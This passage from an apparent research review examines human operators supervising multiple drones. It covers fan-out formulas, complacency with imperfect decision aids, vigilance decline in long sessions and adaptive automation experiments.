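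| Expected number caught | 2 | 2 |
| Expected number missed | 0 | 6 |

An operator supervising four aircraft instead of one faces four times as many failures and gives each aircraft a quarter of the attention. She catches the same number of failures as before, so the number she misses rises by the number added. If she makes *m* checks a minute across *N* aircraft, and each aircraft has *F* failures that stay visible for *w* minutes, she catches a share *mw*/*N* of them (as long as *N* is at least *mw*). The number caught is *NF* × *mw*/*N* = *Fmw*, which doesn't depend on *N*.

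The operator's detection rate has fallen by three-quarters although she works as hard as ever. Whether she is complacent depends on whether she could have checked more. In the square-root model from earlier, the number of other aircraft affects the best interval between checks only if it leaves less time for other work, so that each check does more harm to that work. If the harm per check is unchanged, she should make four times as many checks in total for four aircraft as for one. Checking each aircraft a quarter as often is best only if every check does 16 times as much harm. That is plausible for an operator with a full queue of photographs, but not for one who is watching four aircraft fly straight and level.

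A larger fleet may also make the operator more careful. With more aircraft, she sees a failure sooner, and Parasuraman and Manzey argue that each failure she notices weakens the habit of neglecting the automation. But more aircraft could also leave her less time to act on that caution, so the net effect on complacency is hard to predict.

### One aircraft or two

In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) gave pilots a second aircraft with its own screen, joystick and keypad. There are 24 pilots in the abstract, but the method section and the statistics indicate 36, all aviation students at the University of Illinois. Each flew one mission with a single aircraft and one with two. They had to fly to ten targets and report on them, look for camouflaged bunkers along the way, and watch four gauges per aircraft for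 system failures, which lasted about 30 seconds.

Twelve pilots flew by hand and read everything from the screen. Another twelve flew by hand but heard their instructions and an alarm for each system failure. The remaining twelve had an autopilot and no alarm.

| | By hand, no alarm | By hand, with alarm | Autopilot, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures detected: one aircraft | 85% | 92% | 93% |
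| System failures detected: two aircraft | 73% | 98% | 83% |
| Time to detect a failure: one aircraft | 7.2 s | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
| Time to detect a failure: two aircraft | 10.9 s | 3.9 s | 11.2 s |
| Time to correct it: one aircraft | 11.4 s | 9.4 s | 11.8 s |
| Time to correct it: two aircraft | 10.7 s | 9.8 s | 11.1 s |
| Bunkers found: one aircraft | 57% | 45% | 92% |
| Bunkers found: two aircraft | 40% | 28% | 79% |

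These results partly separate the effects of scanning from those of handling events. The alarm did not reduce the number of failures that pilots had to correct, but it meant they did not have to watch the gauges. With the alarm, the second aircraft had no significant effect on how quickly pilots detected failures, and they detected nearly all of them. Without it, pilots with two aircraft took about three seconds longer to notice a failure, but took no more time to correct it. The extra difficulty therefore seems to lie mainly in looking at the right gauge in time. The results for bunkers also fit this explanation, since no alarm announced them and pilots in all three groups found fewer with two aircraft.

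The gauges on the two workstations were far enough apart that pilots usually had to turn their heads. Putting them together on one display might considerably reduce how much a second aircraft hurts performance. But Wickens and colleagues cite an experiment by Murray and Caldwell in which even a moderate number of displays slowed people's responses on simple tasks.

The detection rates are less certain than the detection times. The fall from 85 to 73 per cent was not statistically significant, while the fall from 93 to 83 per cent was, on a paired test of 12 pilots. If both falls are real, adding a second aircraft would more than double the number of missed failures, because there would be more failures to detect and the pilot would miss a larger share of them. If each aircraft had 100 failures, a pilot flying by hand without an alarm would miss 15 with one aircraft and 54 with two, or 3.6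 times as many. With the autopilot, the number would rise from 7 to 34.

None of this is evidence of complacency, because the pilots weren't failing to check an aid that might be wrong. The autopilot never made a mistake, the alarm sounded for every failure, and pilots without an alarm monitored the gauges themselves.

The experiment suggests that some apparent overload is a matter of choice. In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, pilots who were inspecting a target often failed to deal with an alarm promptly. This time the experimenters offered prizes of $10 and $5 to the best performers in each group of six, and the problem almost disappeared. Other things may have differed between the two experiments, but the earlier pilots were probably giving the inspection priority rather than working at the limit of their abilities. A drop in detection when aircraft are added could likewise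 reflect how operators rank their tasks.

Pilots protected some tasks more than others. They steered as accurately with two aircraft as with one, and reported on the main targets about as quickly. But when they had tasks on both workstations at once, they tended to switch back and forth. Pilots flying by hand without an alarm took longer this way than if they had finished one task before starting the other, so two aircraft can be more than twice as much work as one.

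### From three aircraft to five

The Air Force Academy experiment by Nelson and colleagues compared three aircraft with five. The 24 cadets correctly identified 92 per cent of enemy tanks in both conditions. But with five aircraft, they took longer on average to identify an unknown aircraft (11.9 seconds, up from 8.5) and to accept or reject a new route (7.7 seconds, up from 6.1). They also dealt correctly with fewer of the warning lights (71 per cent, down from 91), and their average workload rating rose from 4.2 to 7.0.

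The cadets had instructions to put identifying unknown aircraft first, followed by routes, tanks and warning lights. Their performance largely matched these priorities, declining most on the warning lights and not at all on the tanks. They also had only ten seconds to respond to the lights, so a delay that would only slow another task could make them miss a light. The cadets seem to have been overloaded and to have managed it fairly sensibly.

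The experiment could also have measured over-acceptance, because every suggested route was either acceptable or not under a simple rule. The experimenters could have compared how often cadets accepted bad routes with three aircraft and with five, but they analysed only how long the decisions took. Slower decisions might mean that cadets examined each route more carefully or that they took longer to get to it, and the average time doesn't distinguish the two.

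Nothing went wrong with the aircraft themselves during the trials. Nelson and colleagues suspected that a fire or a missile hit would make the job so much harder that one person should perhaps supervise no more than two or three aircraft. They describe an earlier Air Force study by Mark Draper and colleagues, which found no significant difference between two and four aircraft except in combination with other variables. Performance may start to fall between four and five aircraft, but differences in tasks and participants could equally explain why the two studies' results differ.

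### Varying the number of aircraft and the accuracy of the aid

To learn whether a larger fleet changes how people use imperfect automation, experimenters have to vary both fleet size and reliability. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, varied both, along with the level of automation, for a total of 18 conditions. Twelve people searched for targets with one, two and four simulated aircraft under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. The decision aid was always right for one group and right 95 per cent of the time for the other. The participants did not know beforehand how accurate it would be.

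Management by consent had clear performance advantages over both alternatives, but the effects on workload, situation awareness and trust also depended on the number of aircraft and the accuracy of the aid. According to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, trust in the less reliable system fell as the number of aircraft rose, but was higher when the operator took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions. The review attributes some of the poorer performance with the unreliable aid to this loss of trust, especially with more aircraft per operator.

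Trust in an automated aid might fall as the number of aircraft rises, even if a larger fleet gives operators more reason to rely on it, because the aid has more chances to make an error they could notice. Suppose an aid that is 95 per cent reliable makes ten recommendations per aircraft. With one aircraft, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. With four aircraft, and therefore 40 recommendations, it is 87 per cent. Most operators would see no errors with one aircraft but would have at least one to notice with four, although the aid is equally reliable in both cases.

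Operators who trust the aid less don't necessarily catch more of its errors. An operator with four aircraft may distrust the aid and still have no time to check it. The detection rate for the aid's errors would show whether operators catch more, but an experiment of this size can measure that rate only roughly. Only the group with the imperfect aid had errors to catch, and only one recommendation in 20 was wrong, so each comparison between the three fleet sizes is based on few errors and few people.

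A lower error rate under management by consent doesn't necessarily mean that operators were more attentive. Because a bad recommendation takes effect only if the operator approves it, management by consent could prevent more errors than management by exception even if operators were equally inattentive under both.

In 2004, Ruff and colleagues published a follow-up with up to four aircraft. *Automation Architecture* discusses the two studies together and says both favoured consent, which conflicts with Cummings and Mitchell's account of the follow-up, mentioned earlier. The safest reading is that consent helped in one small experiment and that its advantage depends on the task. That advantage would probably shrink as the fleet grows, because each additional aircraft adds decisions that must wait for approval.

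### Fan-out

Much of the research on fleet size tries to calculate how many vehicles one person can handle. Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out. The usual calculation needs two averages, which Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, define clearly. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can be expected to perform acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to attend to it to restore or maintain acceptable performance. The formula is

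fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a drone can search by itself for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of the operator's time. The fan-out is 9/3 + 1 = 4. The operator spends three minutes on each of four drones, and the first drone's nine minutes end just as she finishes with the fourth.

The "+ 1" is the drone she is working on, and it counts only if that drone is doing something useful while she does so. Olsen and Wood make this explicit in *Fan-out* by dividing a robot's activity time by the interaction time. A car keeps moving while someone steers it but can hardly be left alone, so its fan-out is about one. A factory robot does nothing while someone sets it up and then works for months. If the drone in the example had to circle idly during the three minutes she spent on it, only three drones would be doing useful work at any time.

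The formula also treats interaction time as fixed. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, remembering what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows. If interaction time rose from three minutes to four in a larger fleet, the fan-out would fall from 4 to 3.25.

A more serious problem is that vehicles don't ask for attention in a convenient order. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that vehicles spend waiting (WT):

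fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. If the drones in the example wait 90 seconds on average, the fan-out drops from 4 to 9/4.5 + 1 = 3. If they wait three minutes, it drops to 2.5. Waiting time also depends on the number of vehicles, so a time measured with four drones may be too long for a fleet of two and too short for eight.

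Cummings and Mitchell estimated these times from the MAUVE experiment described earlier, which used four versions of the schedule display. In the busier missions, waiting reduced the predicted capacity by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the display. A prediction of nine aircraft would fall to about six with the best display and three with the worst. The reduction was smallest with the "super-active" version, which fired weapons automatically.

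Most of the waiting occurred because operators hadn't noticed a problem. These delays made up 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier missions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. They averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for vehicles waiting their turn and 82 seconds for the operator to work out and communicate a solution.

Unnoticed problems are the part of the capacity research that comes closest to complacency. Cummings and Mitchell recorded an unnoticed problem only when the operator was not doing anything else, but they judged this from mouse clicks and other recorded actions. An operator who was studying the schedule or puzzling over a threat would have looked idle, so overload could still be the reason. The delays also increased with the number of unexpected events, which fits overload better than boredom or excessive trust.

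The researchers had predicted that operators with the "super-active" display might miss unexpected problems through complacency. But in the harder missions, these operators had significantly shorter unnoticed delays than those with the "active" display, who became absorbed in rearranging the schedule. Because only three people used each display, the result doesn't rule out complacency, but it shows that an operator can lose track of the fleet by paying too much attention to the automation's advice.

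### Where the limits of five and twelve come from

*Automation Architecture* compares several experiments and finds that estimates of how many vehicles one operator can supervise cluster at four or five when navigation is partly automated and the operator approves each mission decision. Estimates rise to between eight and twelve when automation can act on navigation or mission decisions unless the operator objects. These figures depend heavily on what the experimenters tested and what they counted as success, though people often quote them as limits.

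The comparison lists a maximum of four aircraft for Ruff and colleagues, which was the most they tested. The figure of five comes from a model of a strike mission that counted fuel, missed targets and delays as costs. In the model, performance worsened markedly beyond about five aircraft, and the best number was between two and four. Raising the cost of missed targets relative to fuel would change the best number even if the operator stayed the same.

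The figure of twelve comes from an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, published in 2007, in which 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles in flight. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, while the operator redirected them to urgent new targets and handled secondary tasks of varying complexity. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three objective measures of performance and knew less about the situation. The experimenters tested nothing between 12 and 16, so the limit for this task could be anywhere in that range.

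Supervising twelve missiles is also a different job from supervising twelve reconnaissance drones, because a missile makes a one-way trip and sends the operator no pictures to analyse. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that the share of time an operator is busy may be a better guide to performance than the number of vehicles, and that performance falls noticeably once people are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that rule, an operator could handle 14 missiles that each need 5 per cent of her time, but only four drones that each need 15 per cent.

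The comparison in *Automation Architecture* has a further weakness, which the review acknowledges. Most of the studies relied on experts to judge whether performance was acceptable, and the reviewers assigned the levels of automation afterwards. The experiments differ in vehicles, missions and participants as well as in automation. They show that people can supervise more vehicles when each needs less of them, but can't establish how many additional vehicles a particular increase in automation would allow. (Later studies of delivery drones have gone as high as 96 aircraft per person.)

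### Why a high capacity can hide complacency

Capacity estimates address whether the operator has enough time to supervise the aircraft. She can have enough time and still be complacent, meaning that she checks the automation less often than she should. Because checking takes time, an operator who stops doing it has more time to spare.

In the drone example, suppose the operator spends two of the three minutes examining the route that the computer proposes and one on everything else. If she starts accepting routes without examining them, her interaction time falls to one minute and her fan-out rises from 4 to 9/1 + 1 = 10. If the computer's routes are correct 95 per cent of the time and the experimenter requires only 90 per cent, she will pass the test with ten aircraft. Her calculated capacity would more than double only because she had stopped doing part of her job.

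Trust also affects neglect time. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich note that a user who doesn't trust a robot will intervene sooner, which shortens the measured neglect time, and they call for more research on this. By the same reasoning, a user who trusts the robot too much will leave it alone for longer. They also note that a robot can appear to make good progress towards its goal while heading into a dead end. The time it spends going the wrong way before it gets stuck counts as successful neglect.

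Olsen and Wood first tried to exclude the influence of users by measuring how long a robot could run unattended. This greatly overestimated how long people left robots alone. Video recordings showed users redirecting robots before they reached an obstacle and giving them shorter tasks than the robots could have managed. Some of this intervention was unnecessary, but some prevented failures that the robot could not detect in advance. Counting all intervention as a drain on capacity doesn't distinguish between the two.

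Averages also hide rare failures. Crandall and colleagues argue that neglect time and interaction time are too coarse to predict how a team of vehicles will behave, and replace them with the probabilities that each vehicle will move from one state to another, with or without attention. They model separately how long the operator takes to choose the next vehicle and which one she picks. This better describes where attention goes. However, the time between two interactions includes both deciding what to do next and watching the vehicles, which is the part that matters for a study of complacency. They couldn't separate the two without knowing what the operator intended.

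*Automation Architecture* describes a capacity experiment in which Dunlap tested a system with four, six and eight combat drones that proposed targets and routes for the operator to approve. The final design allowed four drones. Dunlap also found that operators had become used to approving proposals that were usually correct, and that at higher levels of automation they attacked more things that weren't targets. Limiting the number to four gives the operator time to check each proposal, but she may still approve proposals without checking them.

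### The shortage of experiments that vary both

Only a few experiments have varied both the number of aircraft and the reliability of the automation, and Ruff and colleagues' 2002 study is the clearest example. The naval experiments with three displays varied reliability or made failures rare, but kept the number of displays fixed. The ALOA trial that compared one aircraft with three varied the level of automation, and the Air Force Academy experiment varied only the number of aircraft and the style of the map symbols.

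More recent work has not filled the gap. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response* (2025), pilots controlled increasing numbers of uncrewed vehicles and answered questions about where the vehicles were. The main measure was how quickly a pilot's gaze moved in response. This can show whether pilots lose track of a growing fleet, but the experimenters assessed only awareness of location, and a pilot may know exactly where an aircraft is without noticing that its route is wrong.

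The shortage is probably due to the amount of data required. To estimate a detection rate to within about ten percentage points, an experimenter needs roughly 100 failures, and more if several come from the same person. An aid that is 95 per cent reliable has to make 2,000 recommendations to produce 100 errors. Comparing one, two and four aircraft at that reliability takes 6,000 recommendations, and adding an aid that is 99 per cent reliable takes another 30,000. The experimenter would also have to keep the total number of recommendations the same for every fleet size, because otherwise operators with more aircraft would also be busier.

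## Long sessions with little to do

Most of the experiments described so far lasted less than an hour and kept participants busy. Real surveillance missions are longer and slower. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, puts the average shift of a drone pilot at 12 hours in the US Air Force and 8 hours in the Army. Someone who watches a fleet for that long can miss a failure because she is bored, tired or thinking about something else, even if she doesn't trust the automation.

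### Boredom, fatigue and the vigilance decrement

Psychologists call the decline in detection during a long watch the vigilance decrement. In standard laboratory tasks, where a person watches for a rare signal and does nothing else, most of the decline comes in the first 20 to 30 minutes. It can continue for longer. Hart cites two studies of air traffic monitoring in which people became slower to detect conflicts between aircraft, and missed more of them, over two hours.

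Researchers disagree about why attention lapses in long sessions. The psychologist Joel Warm argued that sustained attention is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than they recover, which would mean that operators need rest or easier displays. Others think attention drifts because the task offers too little to hold it, in which case operators need more to do. Neither explanation involves the operator's opinion of the automation.

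Fatigue can come from lack of sleep or from the task itself. Monotony and underload produce passive fatigue, and a person in this state tends to disengage from the task. Boredom overlaps with passive fatigue. Hart describes boredom as partly a judgement that the task is unimportant or unchallenging, and partly a feeling of frustration or dissatisfaction. According to *Boredom in the Workplace* (2016), a review of the research, automation makes boredom worse by removing people from direct, physical contact with the system.

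A bored operator who stops checking the aid may count as complacent, but lowering her trust in it would not help her. As with overload, her performance on tasks without an aid can help show whether trust is the cause, because boredom or fatigue should hurt that performance and too much trust in the aid should not. Lapses caused by trust should also be more common with a more reliable aid, and they shouldn't disappear just because the session is nearly over.

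Supervising several aircraft may hold attention better than a standard vigilance task, because the operator keeps switching between different kinds of work. In one experiment by Warm and colleagues, people searching for targets with simulated drones got worse at detecting threat warnings within about half an hour. In a follow-up, participants could use the mouse to destroy each threat they detected, and the decline disappeared.

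### Four hours in a mock control room

The longest of the multi-vehicle experiments, from MIT, used four-hour sessions in which the system needed the operator's input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*). Hart's thesis gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

Hart used a slowed-down version of the OPS-USERS simulator, in which vehicles search for, track and destroy targets. The vehicles, three aircraft and a boat, moved at a tenth of their usual speed and took almost an hour to cross the map. There were only four targets, and one became discoverable at the start of each hour. Participants sat in groups of three, each running a separate mission. They had a spare screen for the internet and whatever snacks, books and phones they wanted. Each received $125,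 and the best performer won a $250 gift card.

Thirty-nine people took part, but software failures spoiled the data from nine. The remaining 30 were 11 women and 19 men with an average age of 23, and 43 per cent had military experience. Researchers coded each person's attention from video. "Directed" attention meant the participant appeared to be only watching or using the simulator. "Divided" attention meant looking at the simulator while also eating, talking, fidgeting or playing a game on the same screen. "Distracted" covered everything else, including reading, texting and sleeping.

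On average, participants spent 34 per cent of the session in directed attention, 22 per cent in divided attention and 44 per cent distracted. The distracted share ranged from 7 to 79 per cent across individuals. Directed attention fell during the session. Hart's hourly comparisons imply averages of about 46 per cent in the first hour, 34 in the second, 27 in the third and 29 in the fourth.

Participants had little reason to watch continuously, so looking away is weak evidence of complacency. Chat messages arrived with a tone, the replanning button blinked when the planner had a proposal, and a window opened automatically when a vehicle found a target. Participants could look away for long periods and still respond fairly quickly, taking an average of 8.6 seconds to respond to a replanning prompt, 19 seconds to answer a chat question and 21 seconds to create a search task when asked.

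It is unclear whether the participants became slower during the session. In their abstract, Mastracchio and colleagues write that reaction times "generally decreased" over the four hours, as did the ability to maintain directed attention. Taken literally, this means that people responded faster as their attention declined. But the pairing with attention could also mean that their responses got worse, as would be expected from most vigilance research. Hart's averages cover the whole session, so they can't show which reading is right, and these reaction times aren't usable as evidence for or against a vigilance decrement.

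### Making work

The experimenters expected the three prompting intervals to produce three levels of activity, but participants made extra work for themselves. Hart calculated that required tasks took up 1.9 per cent of the session on average, though the MIT News report *Driving drones can be a drag* gives 5 per cent. Participants were busy for 11.4 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between the groups.

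Much of the extra activity was replanning. Each participant received between about 8 and 24 prompts in four hours, depending on the interval, but made an average of 190 additional replans, or one every 76 seconds. People in the faster OPS-USERS experiments had also replanned early when prompts were 120 seconds apart. Most of the time, the automation had given these participants no advice to reject, so boredom is a more natural explanation than distrust for this over-intervention.

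The extra work had mixed effects. Busier participants found targets sooner and destroyed hostile ones more quickly, but their vehicles spent slightly less time tracking targets, a job that the planner mostly did by itself. Tracking averaged 97 per cent and was 0.64 percentage points lower for each additional percentage point of time that the operator was busy. Hart attributes this to unnecessary changes that interrupted the automation's assignments. However, nobody told participants how busy to be, so more capable people may have done more.

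### How well distracted operators performed

Hart scored operators from 0 to 8, where lower is better, based on how many targets they found, how many hostile targets they destroyed, and how quickly they did both. Scores averaged 2.2 and ranged from 0.23 to 5.3. The eight best performers had very different patterns of attention.

| Rank | Score | Directed attention | Distracted | Busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
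| 1 | 0.23 | 75% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 45% | 37% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.31 | 51% | 23% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 31% | 43% | 7% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 56% | 35% | 13% |
| 6 | 0.51 | 21% | 70% | 12% |
| 7 | 0.51 | 17% | 69% | 9% |
| 8 | 0.59 | 41% | 36% | 17% |

The person in second place spent about two hours in a heated political debate with another participant, often with his back to the screen, but he turned round to attend to the mission about 42 times an hour. The woman he was debating with did much worse. She worked on a project on her own laptop while he attended to his mission.

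His result fits the earlier model of checking, because frequent brief looks are enough when problems can be left for several minutes. The same habit would fail in the ALOA weapon task, where a photograph expires after 20 seconds. An operator who glanced at that display once every 86 seconds would see fewer than a quarter of the photographs before they expired.

Mastracchio and colleagues give slightly different figures. They report that the second-best performer was distracted for almost a third of the session and that four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third, compared with three of the top five in Hart's table. The scoring or the coding must have changed between the two accounts, but in both, some people performed very well despite long periods of distraction.

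The data don't support MIT News's stronger claim that operators performed better with a little distraction. Across the whole sample, people with more directed attention tended to score better (a rank correlation of 0.372, *p* = 0.056). The eight best performers were distracted for 41 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 45 per cent for the other 22. Participants also chose their own distractions, so even a clear advantage for distracted people wouldn't have shown that distraction caused it. To test that, an experimenter would have to allow some participants phones and books and deny them to others.

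Hart also used the experiment to test the Yerkes–Dodson law, which predicts that performance drops when people have either too much or too little to do. She concludes that the predicted drop at low workload does not occur in this kind of supervision. Her evidence does not support so firm a conclusion, because the three groups ended up equally busy, and she acknowledges that comparing them neither confirmed nor contradicted the law. She therefore compared the slow mission with the earlier, faster one. More than a third of participants in the slow mission destroyed every hostile target, which nobody had done in the fast mission, but five destroyed none. But the slow mission had only two hostile targets in four hours, while the fast one had five in ten minutes, so destroying every target was much easier in the slow mission.

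As in the other OPS-USERS experiments, the researchers did not mark plans as right or wrong, so an operator could get an excellent score by responding to prompts while accepting poor schedules.

### Two hours with an imperfect aid

The two-hour ALOA session described earlier did have planted errors. Its 131 students had two tasks, counting diamonds and the harder one of telling hostile tanks from friendly ones. In both, they checked an aid that was right either 60 or 86.7 per cent of the time. They had far more to do than the MIT participants, though still not much.

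The session produced the passive fatigue that the experimenters intended. Students' ratings of their engagement fell by 1.31 standard deviations from start to end, while their distress did not change significantly. They rated their workload at about 36 out of 100. They rated it higher with the less reliable aid (40) than with the better one (32), which suggests that checking a poor aid took effort.

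Students with the better aid made more correct decisions in both tasks. The table shows how much accuracy in each 15-minute block differed from the first block, in standard deviations. Asterisks mark changes significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Minutes | Diamonds, better aid | Diamonds, poorer aid | Tanks, better aid | Tanks, poorer aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.49* | −0.95* | −0.79* | −0.29 |
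| 30–45 | +0.37* | −0.28 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| 45–60 | −0.81* | −1.05* | −0.09 | −0.62* |
| 60–75 | −0.07 | −0.40* | −0.47* | −0.53* |
| 75–90 | +0.20 | −0.10 | −1.02* | −1.04* |
| 90–105 | +0.18 | −0.39* | −0.37 | −1.99* |
| 105–120 | +0.28* | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.17 |

Accuracy on the diamonds fluctuated in the first hour but mostly held up in the second. Accuracy on the tanks fell in the second hour, especially with the poorer aid, where it declined from about minute 45 to minute 105. Tank accuracy then returned to its starting level in both groups in the last 15 minutes.

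This decline began much later than the usual vigilance decrement. The experimenters suggest that the light work used up attention slowly, so the harder task suffered first, and only after about an hour. The timing may depend on the mission. In another simulated drone mission, which lasted four hours, performance began to fall after 15 minutes and levelled off by 45 minutes, whether workload was high or low.

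Exhaustion alone doesn't easily explain the recovery at the end. Students could see on the map that the aircraft were nearing the end of their routes, so they probably knew the session was almost over and made a final effort. Excess trust doesn't explain the recovery either, because nothing happened in the last block to make the aid seem less trustworthy. The students could apparently still do the task but had lost some motivation.

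Differences between the pictures may explain some of these changes. Each block had few pictures, and the aid's reliability varied slightly from block to block. In the diamond task, both groups did worse in the second and fourth blocks, as they would if those blocks had harder pictures. An easy final block could also have made the recovery look larger. Varying the order of the pictures between students would separate the effect of time from the effect of the pictures.

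Students also let more pictures expire unopened after the first 45 minutes. Under management by consent, an expired picture gets no decision, so students were not handing the work to the aid by neglecting it. Neglect was about equally common with both aids, but if trust had been the reason, students with the better aid should have neglected more pictures.

### Why agreement with the aid fell

In the ALOA tank task, students agreed with the aid less often over the two hours, and the decline was larger with the poorer aid. In the diamond task, the agreement rate showed no clear trend. The experimenters had expected agreement to rise with fatigue, because tired people tend to save effort and the easiest way to complete either task is to confirm the recommendation without looking closely at the picture.

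At first, students agreed with the aid more often than it was right, so they must have accepted some wrong recommendations. By the end, they agreed with it less often than it was right. If operators simply deferred to the automation when tired, their agreement should have risen towards 100 per cent.

Differences between students don't support that idea either. Students who felt less engaged at the end of the session were no more likely to have agreed with the aid during the second hour, though they did leave more diamond pictures unopened.

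The experimenters think that the students came to treat checking the aid as one more task. To reduce their workload, they increasingly ignored its recommendations and judged the tanks themselves. People do drop tasks when they are tired, but this was a poor way to save effort, especially with an aid that was right nearly 87 per cent of the time.

There are also two less interesting ways for the agreement rate to fall. One is that the students became worse at recognising tanks. Suppose an operator ignores the aid, judges a share *a* of the photographs correctly, and makes her mistakes independently of the aid's. If the aid is right with probability *r*, she will agree with it whenever both are right or both are wrong:

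agreement rate = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

If an operator's own accuracy drops from 90 to 70 per cent, her agreement with the better aid drops from 79 to 65 per cent, even though her attitude to the aid hasn't changed. Her agreement with the poorer aid drops only from 58 to 54 per cent. Declining accuracy should therefore have reduced agreement more with the better aid, but agreement fell more with the poorer one.

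The other possibility is that the experimenters counted expired pictures when they calculated agreement, so growing neglect lowered the rate. They defined agreement as a percentage of trials, which could mean all the pictures or only those the operator opened. If an operator opens seven of eight pictures and confirms the aid's advice on six of them, she has agreed with it in 86 per cent of the pictures she opened but only 75 per cent of all eight. But neglect was similar in the two groups, and the same amount of neglect takes more percentage points off a high agreement rate than off a low one, so this too should have lowered agreement with the better aid more.

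Something else must have changed in how students treated the poorer aid. They may have stopped consulting it, as the experimenters suggest, or gradually realised how often it was wrong. Realising this would be a sensible reason to agree with it less, even without fatigue. However, the students had already practised with the same aid for about an hour, and learning alone doesn't explain why they came to agree with it less often than it was right. Students who had learned to ignore the aid but made some mistakes of their own would produce that result.

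The falling agreement rate also doesn't fully explain the decline in accuracy, because the two changed at different times and accuracy recovered at the end. Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations in each block would show whether students had become more critical or just less consistent. Results from the tasks without an aid, such as clicking on unidentified aircraft, would also help, but the experimenters analysed only the two aided tasks.

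The result is still strong evidence against a general rule that tired operators defer to automation. It applies most clearly to visible recommendations that the operator has to answer. A tired operator could rely on an aid that gives an alert only when it finds a problem simply by doing nothing, and this experiment doesn't show whether operators would do that.

### The same simulator under heavy demand

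Some of the same researchers had earlier set up ALOA to overload people instead of boring them. Overloaded participants were less accurate in the surveillance tasks, neglected more pictures, and used the aid less. Their lower use of the aid is also the opposite of what the usual account of complacency predicts, since busy operators have the most to gain from leaving work to it. Perhaps people under pressure don't have time to consult an aid.

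Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, varied how often the additional tasks occurred and how much the aid did in the two surveillance tasks. More frequent additional tasks increased participants' distress and workload. The level of automation affected how much they relied on the aid, but not their perceived workload.

Overloaded and underloaded operators can thus perform similarly, leaving more pictures unopened and using the aid less. Their feelings differ more clearly. High demand raised distress in Lin's experiment, while the students in the quiet two-hour session lost engagement but didn't become more distressed on average. But the students in that session who reported the most distress also neglected more pictures, so a distress rating can't show what caused any one person's lapses.

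The demands of the task also seem to affect who does well. Lin found that people with more video game experience performed better and felt less distress. In MIT's slow mission, gamers were worse at destroying hostile targets, perhaps because they were used to more stimulation. Only ten of the 30 participants were gamers, however. MIT News reported that conscientiousness was common among MIT's best performers, and Lin found that it was associated with better performance when demands were high. In the two-hour ALOA session, which had more than four times as many participants as MIT's, no personality trait predicted accuracy, agreement or neglect more often than expected by chance.

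## Whether giving work back to the operator helps

Researchers have tried changing the automation's share of the work during a session so that operators are neither overloaded nor bored. This also tests one explanation of complacency, that operators stop checking because they have too little part in a task. If that is right, giving some of the task back should help them catch more of the automation's errors.

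The most direct test predates the multi-aircraft studies. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants did the same kinds of manual task as in the 1993 experiment while an automated routine monitored the engine. In the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught few of the routine's failures. One group then monitored the engine by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only the participants who had monitored poorly did so, and a control group kept the automation throughout. When the routine took over again, the first two groups detected significantly more of its failures.

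This is good evidence that a spell of manual work improves later monitoring, but involvement may not be the reason. Finding malfunctions by hand for ten minutes also gives participants practice at reading the engine display and reminds them that malfunctions happen. Any interruption might also have made them more alert. An experimenter could test these explanations by giving another group ten minutes of a different manual task, which would break the routine without teaching them anything about the engine.

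### Adaptive and adaptable automation

In adaptive automation, the system changes the level of automation while the operator works; in adaptable automation, the operator changes it; and in static automation, it stays the same. Ruff and Calhoun list possible triggers for an adaptive system: critical mission events, the operator's performance, physiological measurements, a model of the operator's thinking, or a mixture of these.

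In the 1996 study, the adaptive system responded to poor monitoring by giving the operator more manual work. In the later studies with several vehicles, the systems responded to poor performance by adding automation, because the researchers took this as a sign of overload. If the real problem is complacency, the operator gets more of the automation that caused it.

| Experiment | What triggers a change | Response to poor performance | Did it measure detection of the automation's errors? |
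|---|---|---|---|
| Engine monitoring, 1996 | A schedule, or poor monitoring | More manual work in the performance-based group | Yes |
| ALOA, adaptive or static | Speed on five kinds of task | More automation in the adaptive condition | No, only general performance |
| ALOA, performance or timer | Speed, or elapsed time | More automation in the performance-based group | No, only general performance |
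| ALOA, adaptive or adaptable | Speed, or the operator's choice | More automation in the adaptive condition | No, only general performance |
| Air and ground vehicles, 2009 | A fixed time, or missed changes on a map | More automation in the adaptive condition | No, only map changes and other tasks |
| MIT alerts | None, since chimes follow a fixed schedule | None | No, only mission scores and attention |

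### The trigger rule in ALOA

The Air Force experiments changed the level of automation for one task, counting diamonds in a picture. *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance* (Miller, 2013) describes the three levels. At the low level, the participant chooses from eight possible answers without advice. At the medium level, the aid highlights one of the eight. At the high level, the participant sees only the aid's answer and has 20 seconds to accept or reject it before the system accepts it automatically. The medium level is therefore management by consent, and the high level is management by exception.

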